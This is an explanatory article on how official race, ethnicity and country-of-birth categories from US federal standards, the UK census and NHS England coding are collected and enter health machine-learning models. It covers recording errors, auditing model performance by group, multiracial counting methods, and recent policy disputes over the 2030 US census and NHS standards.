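# Race, ethnicity and continent-of-birth categories from official statistics in health machine learning

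## What are these categories, and how do they reach a health model?

A race or ethnicity category is a group label from an official list, and people normally choose their own label. Governments draw up these lists to count their populations and to check whether employers and public services treat different groups alike. Hospitals and general practices copy the lists onto their own forms, and the answers go into patient records. Researchers use these records to build health models, which are computer programs that learn from past patients to estimate something about a new one, such as the chance of a heart attack or whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. The United States has a federal standard with a handful of broad groups, while most NHS collections in England still use ethnic groups from the 2001 census.

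### Race, ethnicity, nationality, ancestry and country of birth

These terms overlap in ordinary speech and, to some extent, in their official definitions. The glossary of the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) defines race as a social and political system for classifying and ranking people by beliefs about shared ancestry, which are based on biological similarities that people perceive as innate. A man with a Japanese mother and a White American father can mark both "Asian" and "White" on a US census form, and nobody checks his answer. The U.S. Census Bureau describes its racial categories as a social definition, not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

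Ethnicity is based on claims of shared heritage, such as language, religion or customs; "Korean American" is an ethnic label. British statisticians use the word more broadly. The Government Statistical Service's *Ethnicity harmonised standard* (2011), which gives UK public bodies a common question, states that there is no consensus on what makes an ethnic group, and lists physical appearance as an element, along with ancestry, culture and religion. A British "ethnic group" therefore covers much of what American forms have treated as race.

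Nationality is a legal status, and country of birth is where a person was born. The Office for National Statistics' *How we measure international migration* illustrates both with invented people. Lucy, born in Cyprus to British parents working there with the armed forces, is a British national but counts as non-UK-born. Imran, who was born in Pakistan and went to school in the UK, holds only a Pakistani passport but feels British, so he answers "British" when a survey interviewer asks about nationality.

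Ancestry means where a person's ancestors came from. A Colombian, for example, may descend from people who lived in western Europe, West Africa and South America 600 years ago. Genetic ancestry is narrower because it follows only the lines of the family tree through which a person inherited DNA, and most of a person's distant ancestors passed on none. Continental labels are coarser than either. The National Academies point out that Americans often call both a person from Japan and a person from India "Asian".

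One person can give a different answer under each heading. *The law on race discrimination*, a guide from the British workplace advice service Acas, gives the example of someone born in the UK to Nigerian parents. This person has black skin, British nationality and Nigerian national origin, and could suffer discrimination over any combination of the three. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination based on "protected characteristics", including race, which covers colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. The nearest US counterparts are Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programmes, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which applies to health programmes and adds sex, age and disability.

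### Why health data use official categories

The lists were not made to predict illness. The Government Statistical Service says its question collects basic information for general surveys and should not replace the more detailed questions in specialist surveys. Health researchers have decent reasons for using the categories anyway.

The first reason health models use ethnicity labels is convenience, since the labels are already in the record and most alternatives are not. The Office for National Statistics notes that few administrative datasets in the UK hold country of birth, which comes mainly from surveys. Hospital admissions files, for example, usually have a column for ethnicity but none for birthplace.

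The categories also come with population counts, which are needed to calculate rates. Suppose a city's hospitals record 300 asthma admissions of Bangladeshi patients in a year, each a different person. The admission rate is 3 in 100 if the city has 10,000 Bangladeshi residents, but 1 in 100 if it has 30,000. Only the census supplies the number of residents, and the rate is accurate only if the hospitals and the census categorise people in the same way. NHS England's *Ethnicity Recording Improvement Plan* reports complaints that data from hospitals using the 2001 categories are hard to compare with the 2021 census.

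Civil rights and equality monitoring also requires group labels, because investigators cannot calculate disparities between groups unless group membership is recorded. The U.S. Census Bureau lists redistricting, equal employment and the assessment of racial disparities in health among the uses of its race data. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) treated race as a social construct that changes over time, but still concluded that the data were necessary despite measurement problems. In July 2026 HHS, the federal health department, sharply changed US enforcement by ending disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, so a funded hospital no longer breaches them through a policy's unequal effects alone. The data are still needed, because the department will weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination and, as LeadingAge,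 an association of care providers for older people, notes, the change applies only to Title VI.

### From a form to a column

A woman in England whose parents came from Jamaica might fill in a form at an outpatient clinic with the question "What is your ethnic group?" and tick "Caribbean". The system should work this way, with patients choosing their own answers from a list they can see in full.

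Someone else often reports a person's ethnicity, as parents do for young children. Under the Government Statistical Service's guidance, a person answering for an absent member of the household should pick what that member would choose, and interviewers should never use their own judgement. Receptionists and nurses sometimes do use theirs, judging by NHS England's request that hospitals stop staff determining ethnicity by observation. The Race Disparity Unit, a team inside the UK government, assumes in *Differences in the quality of ethnicity data* (2021) that the better the informant knows the person, the closer the answer comes to what the person would have said. But even relatives make mistakes. In Scotland, where the person registering a death chooses an ethnic group for the deceased, an official analysis estimated that many wrong entries came from guessing ethnicity from country of birth.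 The analysts recommended putting the ethnicity question before the one on birthplace.

The answer then becomes a code. English hospital datasets use the code Z for patients who declined to answer and 99 for patients whom nobody asked or who could not reply. A blank or invalid entry is a third case. The NHS stores its inpatient, outpatient, emergency, mental health and community datasets separately, so staff have to record ethnicity again in each. If the same woman later arrives unconscious by ambulance, her emergency record may well have 99, while her outpatient record still has "Caribbean".

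Her general practice may hold something different, perhaps "Black British". OpenCodelists' *Ethnicity*, a published list that researchers use to turn health-record codes into categories, contains both of those terms, along with "Turkish", "Sinhalese" and "Hindu", all tagged as categories of the 2001 census. A researcher who links the three records must decide which entry to use and will probably want groups large enough to compare, so both usable entries go under "Black". Since model-fitting software works on numbers, the woman becomes a 1 in a column headed "Black" and a 0 in the columns for other groups. Patients with no usable code drop out of the dataset or go into a column headed "unknown", which usually erases the difference between refusing to answer and never having been asked.

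The person who builds a model may not know how its race and ethnicity labels were recorded. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 papers and found that 308 of them, about two thirds, relied entirely on public datasets. Among the most popular was MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records. A developer who downloads such a dataset cannot ask the admissions staff who supplied each label.

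### Model input and audit key

The column has two main uses. It can be a model input, meaning one of the variables from which the model calculates its prediction. An auditor can also use it as an audit key, to split patients into groups and compare how well the model performs in each. In this role it plays no part in the prediction.

A model might estimate a patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year from age, blood pressure and the number of earlier admissions. If the developer tests it on all patients together, ethnic category plays no role. If an auditor sorts the same predictions by ethnic group and compares the errors, the category is an audit key, and patients' scores don't change. If the developer adds the category to the model's variables, it is an input, and two patients alike in age, blood pressure and past admissions can receive different scores because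 of their recorded group. The category is both an input and an audit key if an auditor also compares this second model's errors by group.

People often conflate using a category as a model input with using it to audit the model, but an argument against one use is not necessarily an argument against the other. Removing the category from the inputs does not guarantee equal performance across groups. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model built for a question unrelated to race, such as one-year mortality, may still perform differently across racial groups. An auditor needs the category labels to check for such differences.

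In the US, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 forbids discrimination through any patient-care decision tool. As HHS explained in a letter on AI, the rule also requires health programmes to take reasonable steps to identify and reduce the risk from tools that use race, color or national origin as input variables. A federal court vacated parts of the rule in October 2025, but according to LeadingAge those parts concerned sex discrimination.

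Published research is often unclear about which use it involves. In the review by Liu and colleagues, race or ethnicity was the attribute that fairness researchers examined most often, appearing in 261 of the 467 papers (55.9%). Researchers stated explicitly in only 62 papers (13.3%) whether the attributes they studied, race or any other, were among the model's predictors. A reader of one of the other papers may learn that a model does worse for one group without learning whether the group label was one of the model's inputs.

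### Measuring performance in each group

An auditor needs to measure a model's performance. Suppose the admission model flags high-risk patients for a nurse's phone call, and a year later the auditor counts the outcomes in two groups. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 200 |
| Admitted during the year | 100 | 40 |
| Admitted, and flagged beforehand | 80 | 24 |
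| Not admitted | 900 | 160 |
| Not admitted, but flagged | 90 | 16 |
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 15% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition, here an admission, whom the model flags. It is 80 out of 100 in group A, or 80%, and 24 out of 40 in group B, or 60%. The combined figure of 74% does not show this gap. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags. It is 90 out of 900 in group A and 16 out of 160 in group B, or 10% in each.

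Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 50 patients a risk of 20% each, about ten of them should be admitted to hospital. In group A, the average prediction of 10% matches the observed rate of 100 in 1,000. In group B, the model predicted 15% on average but 20% were admitted, so it underestimates that group's risk. An auditor can check calibration for all patients together or within a group, and a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a small group.

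These figures all assume that the auditor has put each patient in the right group. Misclassification means that the recorded category differs from the one the person would choose. It is non-differential if, within a group, the error is unrelated to the outcome and to the model's score, as with a random typing slip, and differential if it is related to either. Suppose hospital staff have recorded a quarter of group B as group A, including ten of the 40 group B patients who went into hospital. If the errors were random, the model would on average have flagged six of those ten and missed four. Sensitivity would stay at 60% (18 of 30) in the recorded group B and would be 78% (86 of 110) in the recorded group A.

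If all ten mislabelled patients are instead ones the model missed, recorded group B shows a sensitivity of 80% (24 of 30) and recorded group A 73% (80 of 110). The audit then wrongly identifies group A as the worse served, even though the number of wrong labels among the admitted patients is the same. This scenario is plausible because a person with few earlier admissions tends to get a low score and has also had few chances to correct a receptionist's guess.

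Even a label that the patient would have chosen can be the wrong thing to measure. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to stand for. A self-chosen ethnic group is a reasonable measure of how people identify, but it may be a poor proxy for the genetic variant, poverty or skin colour that a modeller wants it to represent. Were and colleagues warn developers not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation, and note that differences between racial groups often reflect social, economic and environmental influences that the model has left out. Some researchers have used the quantity of interest itself where it can be observed directly. For example, skin tone was a particularly popular attribute for fairness analysis in the skin cancer studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed.

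## How does the United States define race and ethnicity in official statistics?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the race and ethnicity categories for the whole federal government. It publishes them in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, and the Census Bureau applies them in the census and its surveys. Under the latest version (OMB, 2024), no agency has to collect data on race, but any agency that does must use the directive's categories, whether the data come from surveys, grant programme records or civil rights reports from private companies.

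### From four races to seven categories

OMB drew up the first version of the directive in 1977, largely because federal agencies needed comparable figures to enforce new civil rights laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) lists its four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. Separately, a person was either of Hispanic origin or not. Someone of mixed descent went into the category "which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". The daughter of a Black father and a White mother was therefore classified as Black if her community saw her as Black, even if she did not see herself that way.

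The 1997 version made a person's own answer the preferred source and let people choose more than one race. It also split Asians and Pacific Islanders into two groups, which made five races. Hispanic origin remained a separate question. A Mexican American would answer yes to that question and then find no race on the list that resembled "Mexican". Since 2005, a law has required the census and the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's largest survey, to offer "Some Other Race". Other federal forms may not offer it unless a law requires them to.

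In March 2024, OMB replaced the separate questions on race and ethnicity with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" People select all the answers that apply from seven minimum categories. These include "Hispanic or Latino" and a new category, "Middle Eastern or North African", whose members the government had previously classed as White. Selecting only one category, such as "Hispanic or Latino", counts as a complete answer. Agencies must treat the seven categories equally, and their forms may not suggest that some are races and others ethnicities. Researchers have since used these seven categories to test medical language models.

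Agencies must normally collect finer detail too. Under "Asian", for instance, a form offers Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese. A Pakistani or Hmong respondent uses "Another group", ideally with a space to write in. OMB chose the groups that were largest in the 2020 census because small samples often prevent agencies from publishing figures for a group. "American Indian or Alaska Native" has no required tick boxes, only a space to write in. An agency can ask to collect just the seven broad categories if it thinks the detail is not worth the extra burden or the risk to privacy.

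### What the definitions mix

The definitions, slightly condensed, with a few of OMB's examples:

| Minimum category | Who belongs to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | People with origins in the original peoples of North, Central and South America | Navajo Nation, Aztec, Maya |
| Asian | People with origins in the original peoples of Central, East, Southeast or South Asia | Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino |
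| Black or African American | People with origins in the Black racial groups of Africa | Jamaican, Nigerian, Somali |
| Hispanic or Latino | People of Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, or other Central or South American or Spanish culture or origin | Salvadoran, Dominican, Guatemalan |
| Middle Eastern or North African | People with origins in the original peoples of that region | Lebanese, Iranian, Israeli |
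| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | People with origins in the original peoples of Hawaii, Guam, Samoa or other Pacific islands | Samoan, Tongan, Fijian |
| White | People with origins in the original peoples of Europe | English, Italian, Polish |

Five of the seven categories define membership by descent from the original peoples of a region. The definition of "Black or African American" refers to the "Black racial groups of Africa", so the reader must already know which groups are Black. Only "Hispanic or Latino" mentions culture. These criteria overlap, so a woman from Madrid is White by descent and Hispanic by culture, and a Maya man from Guatemala fits an example in two rows.

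Most of the examples OMB gives for its categories are nationalities, which may not match descent. It gives "Fijian" as an example of a Pacific Islander, but many Fijians have ancestors from India and would be Asian by descent. Afghans appear under "Asian" and Iranians under "Middle Eastern or North African", although the two countries share a border and many people in both speak varieties of Persian. OMB acknowledges that its definitions rely heavily on nationality, which it regards as only one component of identity. It declined to publish a list assigning every nationality to a category, and leaves the choice to the individual.

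OMB, like the Census Bureau, says it does not define its categories biologically, and it calls them "socio-political constructs". For example, OMB left out a Middle Eastern or North African group in 1997 because people could not agree on whether to define it by language, geography or something else. It added the group in 2024, after agencies had done more research and nearly all the public comments on the subject had supported the idea. An Egyptian American patient recorded as White on the old form therefore has a separate category on the new form, although her body and ancestry have not changed. Anyone comparing her old and new records has to convert one to the other.

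### The evidence for a single question

The old questions worked badly for Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. These responses are almost useless for comparing races.

The Census Bureau had already tested alternatives in its 2015 National Content Test, with a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million housing units. Some households got separate questions on race and Hispanic origin and others a combined one, with or without a box for Middle Eastern or North African people. The Bureau then re-interviewed about 75,000 cases to learn how people understood the questions and preferred to identify. According to OMB, this and other Bureau research found that a combined question reduced confusion and drastically cut the number of Hispanic people choosing "Some Other Race".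 Some drop was almost inevitable once "Hispanic or Latino" was an answer option, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the new answers are more accurate. The Congressional Research Service notes a result that also supports a combined question. In an experiment alongside the 2010 census, people were more likely to answer a combined question than a separate one on Hispanic origin.

Critics worried that Afro-Latinos, such as Black Dominicans, might tick "Hispanic or Latino", feel that they had answered, and not be counted as Black. The 2015 test found no significant difference in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos between the two designs. The estimate was slightly higher when the combined question included detailed boxes and space to write. But in later interviews with Afro-Latinos, about half chose only "Hispanic or Latino" on a combined question, although all of them had chosen both that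 and "Black or African American" when they signed up for the study. The large test is better evidence about national totals, but the interviews show that an individual can be recorded as Black on one form and not on another.

The test also showed which people would use the new Middle Eastern or North African box. Many commenters wanted the group to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but most respondents from those groups did not choose it:

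| Respondents | Main answer without the new box | Same answer with the new box | Chose the new box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | White, 90.8% | 79.0% | 12.6% |
| Somali | Black or African American, 96.2% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Sudanese | Black or African American, 98.4% | 87.2% | 8.0% |

OMB therefore left all three out of its examples for the new category, listed "Somali" under "Black or African American" and called for more research. The figures support that decision more clearly for Somalis than for the other two groups. About one in eight Armenians chose the new category, and the change in the form alone reduced the share answering "White" by almost 12 percentage points.

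Small changes in wording also affect how people answer. An expert group advising OMB wanted the instructions to include "Note, you may report more than one group", to encourage people of mixed background to tick several boxes. When agencies tested the sentence, considerably fewer people ticked several boxes, and OMB dropped it.

### Who supplies the answer

OMB recognises four ways of obtaining a person's category. In self-report, people answer for themselves. In proxy reporting, someone who knows the person answers, as a daughter might for a father with dementia. Record matching copies the answer from an existing record about the same person. In observer identification, someone judges the category by looking at the person. Agencies should use self-report wherever possible. Those that rely on observers need not collect the detailed groups, which is sensible, since observers cannot reliably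 tell a Haitian from a Jamaican by sight.

Most of the public comments on this subject leaned towards banning proxy answers. A few defended observation because it measures how others perceive a person, which can be the right thing to measure. If a doctor gives less pain relief to patients who look Black to him, his perception matters more than the race they report. But it is a problem when a dataset mixes observed and self-reported labels without saying which is which. For statistical surveys, OMB requires agencies to record the method and make it available to users. For administrative data, it asks for this only where feasible, and health models learn mostly from this kind of record.

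Federal forms may not include a "prefer not to respond" box either, although answering is nearly always voluntary. People who object to the question skip it, and their forms look the same as those of people who missed it. English hospitals, by contrast, have a separate code for refusal.

### Counting people who choose several groups

OMB describes three ways to count people who tick more than one box. Suppose that of a clinic's 100 patients, 50 ticked only "White", 16 only "Black or African American", 12 only "Hispanic or Latino", 8 only "Asian" and 2 only "American Indian or Alaska Native". The other 12 ticked "White" and one other category: 6 ticked "Hispanic or Latino", 3 "Black or African American" and 3 "American Indian or Alaska Native". Nobody ticked the two remaining categories.

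| | Alone or in combination | Each combination separately | One multiracial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62 | 50 | 50 |
| Black or African American | 19 | 16 | 16 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Asian | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Hispanic or Latino and White | | 6 | |
| Black or African American and White | | 3 | |
| American Indian or Alaska Native and White | | 3 | |
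| Multiracial and/or Multiethnic | | | 12 |
| Total | 112 | 100 | 100 |

The "alone or in combination" approach counts people once in every group they chose. The total exceeds 100 because 12 patients appear twice. OMB recommends this approach for finding everyone who might share an experience, such as discrimination or a higher risk of disease. Counting each combination separately keeps the most information and adds up to 100, but it produces tiny groups. An agency can limit the table to common combinations and combine the rest in a final row.

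Using a single multiracial group gives the simplest table but loses the most detail. It puts three of the clinic's five American Indian or Alaska Native patients in a group made up mainly of people with other backgrounds. OMB warns that, nationally, this approach may move over half of all American Indians and Alaska Natives, and over half of Pacific Islanders, into the multiracial group. OMB tells agencies to use this approach only alongside one of the others.

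The choice of whom to count also affects an audit. Suppose a model makes a wrong prediction for one of the two patients who ticked only "American Indian or Alaska Native" and correct predictions for the three who also ticked "White". Its error rate for the group is 20% if the auditor counts all five patients and 50% if the auditor counts only the first two. Five patients are too few to judge a model, but the same arithmetic applies to 5,000.

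Much existing data follows an older practice. In most civil rights reporting under the 1997 standards, agencies counted anyone who answered Hispanic only as Hispanic and published race only for everyone else. Under that practice, the clinic would report 18 Hispanic patients, 50 White, 16 Black, 8 Asian, 2 American Indian or Alaska Native, and 6 of more than one race. The 2024 version of the standards rules out this practice for federal tables because the practice applies one rule to Hispanic people and another to everybody else.

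### Why the multiracial population grew so fast

The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010, or 2.9% of the population, to 33.8 million in 2020, or 10.2%. Contreras (2026), in *Race questions face new fight ahead of 2030 Census*, reports that the Census Bureau attributes part of the increase to demographic change, but a substantial share to better question design, coding and processing.

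The Census Bureau codes each response by assigning it a number (Census Bureau, 2024), and its code list determines which category a written answer counts towards. The 2020 form added lines under "White" and "Black" where people could write their origins, and the Bureau processed more of what they wrote than it had in 2010. For example, a man with Irish forebears and a Haitian grandmother who ticked only "White" in both censuses would have counted as White in 2010. If he wrote "Irish, Haitian" on the new line in 2020, the Bureau would have coded "Haitian" as Black and counted him as multiracial. A man who ticked "White" and wrote "Mexican" beneath it would also have counted as multiracial, because the 1997 standards did not treat Mexican as a race and the Bureau coded it as "Some Other Race".

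Health researchers can easily draw the wrong conclusion if they use census counts to calculate rates. If hospitals had recorded the same number of multiracial asthma patients in both years, the admission rate would appear to have fallen by almost three quarters, even if nobody's asthma had improved.

### Delays to the 2024 standard

The 2024 version is still in force, but the government has been slow to adopt it and may yet change it. A White House official said in 2025 that the Trump administration was reconsidering the changes, according to *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. OMB originally required agencies to submit plans by September 2025 and convert all their existing forms by March 2029. In September 2025 it extended both deadlines, to March 2026 for plans and 28 September 2029 for forms. In March 2026 it postponed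 the deadline for plans again, to 28 March 2027, but left the deadline for forms unchanged.

Some agencies have already switched. The American Community Survey was supposed to follow in 2027, and the Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) scheduled the first results for September 2028. In May 2026 the Bureau dropped the change and kept the 1997 questions, citing the latest extension. This reason is weak, because the extension applied only to agencies' plans, and OMB had told agencies in 2024 that they did not need to finish their plans before adopting the new question. The League of Women Voters also complained that the Bureau had announced its decision in a supporting document rather than in its public notice.

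The dispute is partly about whether the government should classify people this finely. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) quotes the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russ Vought, which argues that more categories generate more grievances and more programmes based on race. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped write the new standards, could see no reason for the reversal other than the administration's policy priorities, given that the Bureau had tested the question for over a decade.

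### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. Every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. The proposed rule covers only the questionnaires used to count the population. The American Community Survey and other federal surveys could continue to ask about race, and Directive 15 would still apply to them. The proposed rule would not remove the question from hospital forms either.

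The Census Bureau's main reason is constitutional. In the proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), it argues that the sole constitutional purpose of the census is to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. It says this count should be "colorblind" and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics" could distort it. Contreras summarises the Bureau's practical arguments that more people might fill in a shorter form and that existing government records could replace some of the questions.

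Opponents reply that the census has many other uses, including drawing voting districts and enforcing civil rights law. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, told the Bureau that the proposed changes, which would also exclude most immigrants from the count used to allocate seats, would worsen the undercount of Latinos and make them less visible. Civil rights advocates told Contreras that using records would give the government more power to decide a person's race. In the directive's terms, the Bureau would move from self-report to record matching. It already combines records to assign race in administrative data, but it has not said whether that system would replace people's own answers in 2030.

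For health research, the most serious objection is that surveys that kept the question would have no matching census figures to weight their results to. Statisticians weight nearly every other survey to census counts, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a consortium of groups critical of the proposal. Suppose a health survey reaches 1,000 people in a state, 80 of them Black, and the census shows that 12% of the state's residents are Black. Statisticians give each Black respondent a weight of 1.5, so that the 80 stand for 120. Without a census question, they would have to get the 12% from somewhere else. The American Community Survey is an obvious candidate, but it was not designed to count the population, according to the census consultant quoted in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026). Records might fill the gap, but nobody can say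 how well until the Bureau explains how it would use them.

The Bureau extended the comment deadline from 13 October to 2 November and received 149,928 comments. An outside analysis of the 52,424 comments published by mid-October found that 86% opposed the proposal as a whole, though people who comment on a government docket are not a random sample. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) counts 153 House Democrats against the rule and 45 House Republicans in favour.

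In early December 2026, Hands Off Our Census still listed no final decision. The Census Bureau must send Congress the topics of the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. Congress has the final say over the census. Michigan Public notes that a new administration taking office in 2029 could reverse the plans.

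## How do the ONS and the NHS in England classify ethnicity?

The UK has no equivalent of Directive 15 that binds every public body. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the census in England and Wales and writes its ethnicity question, while Scotland and Northern Ireland write their own. The Government Statistical Service recommends a common question, the harmonised standard, but public bodies don't have to use it. The NHS in England, however, has a compulsory list, which dates from 2001.

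### The 2021 census question

In the 2021 census, people in England and Wales first chose one of five broad groups and then one option within it. The Government Statistical Service (2025) gives the list for England, which appears here with the named options in alphabetical order:

| Broad group | Options |
|---|---|
| White | English, Welsh, Scottish, Northern Irish or British; Gypsy or Irish Traveller; Irish; Roma; Any other White background |
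| Mixed or Multiple ethnic group | White and Asian; White and Black African; White and Black Caribbean; Any other Mixed or Multiple background |
| Asian or Asian British | Bangladeshi; Chinese; Indian; Pakistani; Any other Asian background |
| Black, Black British, Caribbean or African | African; Caribbean; Any other Black, Black British or Caribbean background |
| Other ethnic group | Arab; Any other ethnic group |

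Of the 19 options, 14 name a group and five are residual categories. Each residual category has a write-in box, as does "African", where a person might write "Ghanaian". The Government Statistical Service's *Evaluation of Evidence to Assist in the Development of a new Ethnic Group...* reports that 10.6% of people chose a residual category. The share of people without a suitable option may be higher, because some tick the closest fit to avoid having to write.

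The question allows only one answer, so a person who is both Asian and Roma has to choose. People of mixed descent have their own broad group, but its three named options all include "White". The son of an Indian father and a Jamaican mother therefore belongs in "Any other Mixed or Multiple background", while on the new American form he could tick both "Asian" and "Black or African American".

Respondents in Wales saw the same groups under headings that included "Asian Welsh" and "Black Welsh". Scotland's 2022 census had boxes for "Polish" and "Showman or Showwoman", asked people of mixed background to write in their answer, and put African people under a different heading from Caribbean and Black people. Northern Ireland used a single list of ten options, with a box for "Filipino" but none for "Pakistani". A Polish nurse would therefore be counted as "Polish" in Scotland, "Any other White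 background" in England and "White" in Northern Ireland.

The word "English" appears only under "White" on the form for England. In November 2026 Josh Babarinde, the president of the Liberal Democrats, introduced a bill to add "Black English" and "Asian English". It has sponsors from three parties, but MPs are unlikely to consider it further, according to *Lib Dem MP brings ‘St George’s bill’...* (Self, 2026).

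### Why the NHS still uses the 2001 list

An early edition of the NHS Data Dictionary, the reference manual for NHS data in England, made the 2001 census categories compulsory for all statistical datasets from 1 April 2001, four weeks before the census. In July 2026 the dictionary's *ETHNIC CATEGORY* entry still described them as the mandatory national standard. Datasets on inpatients, outpatients, emergency care, cancer, mental health and diagnostic imaging use them.

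| Broad group in 2001 | NHS codes | Difference in the 2021 census |
|---|---|---|
| White | A British; B Irish; C Any other White background | Adds "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" and "Roma" |
| Mixed | D White and Black Caribbean; E White and Black African; F White and Asian; G Any other mixed background | Same four options |
| Asian or Asian British | H Indian; J Pakistani; K Bangladeshi; L Any other Asian background | Includes "Chinese" |
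| Black or Black British | M Caribbean; N African; P Any other Black background | Same three options |
| Other ethnic groups | R Chinese; S Any other ethnic group | Adds "Arab"; "Chinese" is now under "Asian" |
| No group recorded | Z Not stated; 99 Not known | |

The dictionary calls this the "16+1" list, meaning 16 groups plus "not stated". It lacks three of the 19 groups on the census. An Iraqi man who ticks "Arab" on the census has to choose another option on a hospital form, probably "Any other ethnic group". Roma and Traveller patients also lack a matching option, although NHS England describes the inequalities they face in healthcare as profound.

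The census moved "Chinese" into the Asian group in 2011, but the NHS list still has it under "Other", which can mislead someone who uses only the broad groups. For example, an analyst who divides the number of "Asian" patients at a hospital by the number of "Asian" residents in the census counts Chinese people among the residents but not among the patients.

Hospitals can record more detail by adding a second character to the code for local use, provided that the result still fits into one of the 16 groups. NHS Connect's *Diagnostic Data Services*, a technical guide, lists CH for Turkish and CK for Italian, both of which count nationally as C, "Any other White background". Some NHS organisations have invented their own codes, which analysts have to map to the national list. General practices use a much longer vocabulary. OpenCodelists' *Active and inactive ethnicity codes* includes "Finns"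 and "Ewe", a people of Ghana and Togo.

NHS England says the old categories do not reflect the country's present diversity and can hide inequalities within groups, and it has promised to replace them. Replacing them is difficult because dozens of dataset specifications refer to these codes, and hospitals would have to change their software, retrain staff and convert old records. The NHS is also waiting for two reviews, neither of which is finished.

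### "Not stated", "not known" and blank

Hospital records use the code Z when a patient refused to state their ethnicity and 99 when the patient was not asked or could not answer. Both codes are distinct from a blank. The NHS Data Dictionary's *ETHNIC CATEGORY CODE 2001* entry reserves Z for people who had the chance to answer.

The difference matters to anyone trying to improve the data. Suppose three clinics each have 1,000 patients and have recorded an ethnic group for 80% of them. At the first clinic, the other 200 are all coded Z, which suggests that patients do not trust the clinic with the information or cannot see why it wants it. That clinic needs to explain to patients why it asks. At the second, they are all coded 99, so the receptionists are probably not asking and need training. At the third, they are all blank, perhaps because the software lets staff skip the field, in which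 case the software needs to change.

In practice, staff do not apply the codes consistently. A receptionist who is embarrassed to ask may enter Z, which wrongly records a refusal. At least one dataset, on stop-smoking services, does not accept 99, which could lead staff to enter Z or guess.

None of these codes means the same as "any other ethnic group" (S). A patient coded S has answered the question, and an analyst can count that answer. However, in one of the measures of success in its plan, NHS England gives "any other background" and "not known" as examples of the same kind of category.

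### The NHS's interim advice and its unfinished standard

In April 2025 NHS England advised teams, as an interim measure, to use the 2021 census codes for any new data product that cannot wait for the new standards, and to leave existing products unchanged until the Government Statistical Service publishes its guidance. NHS England describes this advice as best practice, not official policy. At the time it expected the new harmonised standard in December 2025, but the Government Statistical Service now plans to publish it in spring 2027.

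Waiting spares hospitals from converting their records twice, but it also leaves new and old datasets using different lists for at least two years. A developer who links them may find Roma patients only in the new data.

The NHS's own review, the Unified Information Standard for Protected Characteristics, covers how the NHS records ethnicity and the other characteristics protected by the Equality Act, for both patients and staff. According to NHS England's *Review of progress in 2025/26* (2026), the project's reports were still unpublished in March 2026. NHS England's target for the following year was to "move to publish the reports".

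In a written answer to Parliament, *Department of Health and Social Care: Ethnic Groups*, the minister Ahmed (2026) said that the ONS had invited the department to give evidence to the review of the harmonised standard. The department did not respond and deferred to NHS England, which has followed the review throughout. In October 2026 another minister, Smyth (2026), told MPs in *Lord Mann’s review of antisemitism and other forms of racism in the NHS* that the department had appointed a supplier to lead a public consultation on the Unified Information Standard. The consultation is due to begin in early 2027. The government plans to abolish NHS England and move many of its functions into the department, so NHS England may not finish the work.

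### A question that allows several answers

The Government Statistical Service has been reviewing the harmonised standard since 2022 and has involved more than 9,500 members of the public in its latest research. The Government Statistical Service's *Review of the ethnicity harmonised standard* (2025) sets out a redesigned question with these main changes:

| Old question | Redesigned question |
|---|---|
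| One answer | Select all that apply |
| Only the options within the chosen broad group | All options, whichever broad group a person chooses |
| Five residual categories | One space to write in |
| Options ordered by frequency | Alphabetical order |
| Four options for mixed backgrounds | More options for mixed backgrounds |

On the new form, a person could select both "Asian" and "Roma". The options are in alphabetical order, in response to a complaint that the old form seemed to favour White British people. The reviewers also tried restructuring the question to avoid the colour terms "Black" and "White". They kept the existing terms, partly because most people who would have identified as Black on the old form still did so on the alternatives.

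The five broad groups will stay, because government departments compare many of their figures with the census. It is not yet clear how people who give several answers will fit into them. A man who ticks "Indian" and "Caribbean" could count as Asian, Black, Mixed or some combination. If everyone who gives several answers counts as "Mixed", that group may grow simply because the form has changed, as the American multiracial population did between 2010 and 2020. The Government Statistical Service is still working on guidance for publishing the results, and it accepts that the new question will disrupt comparisons over time.

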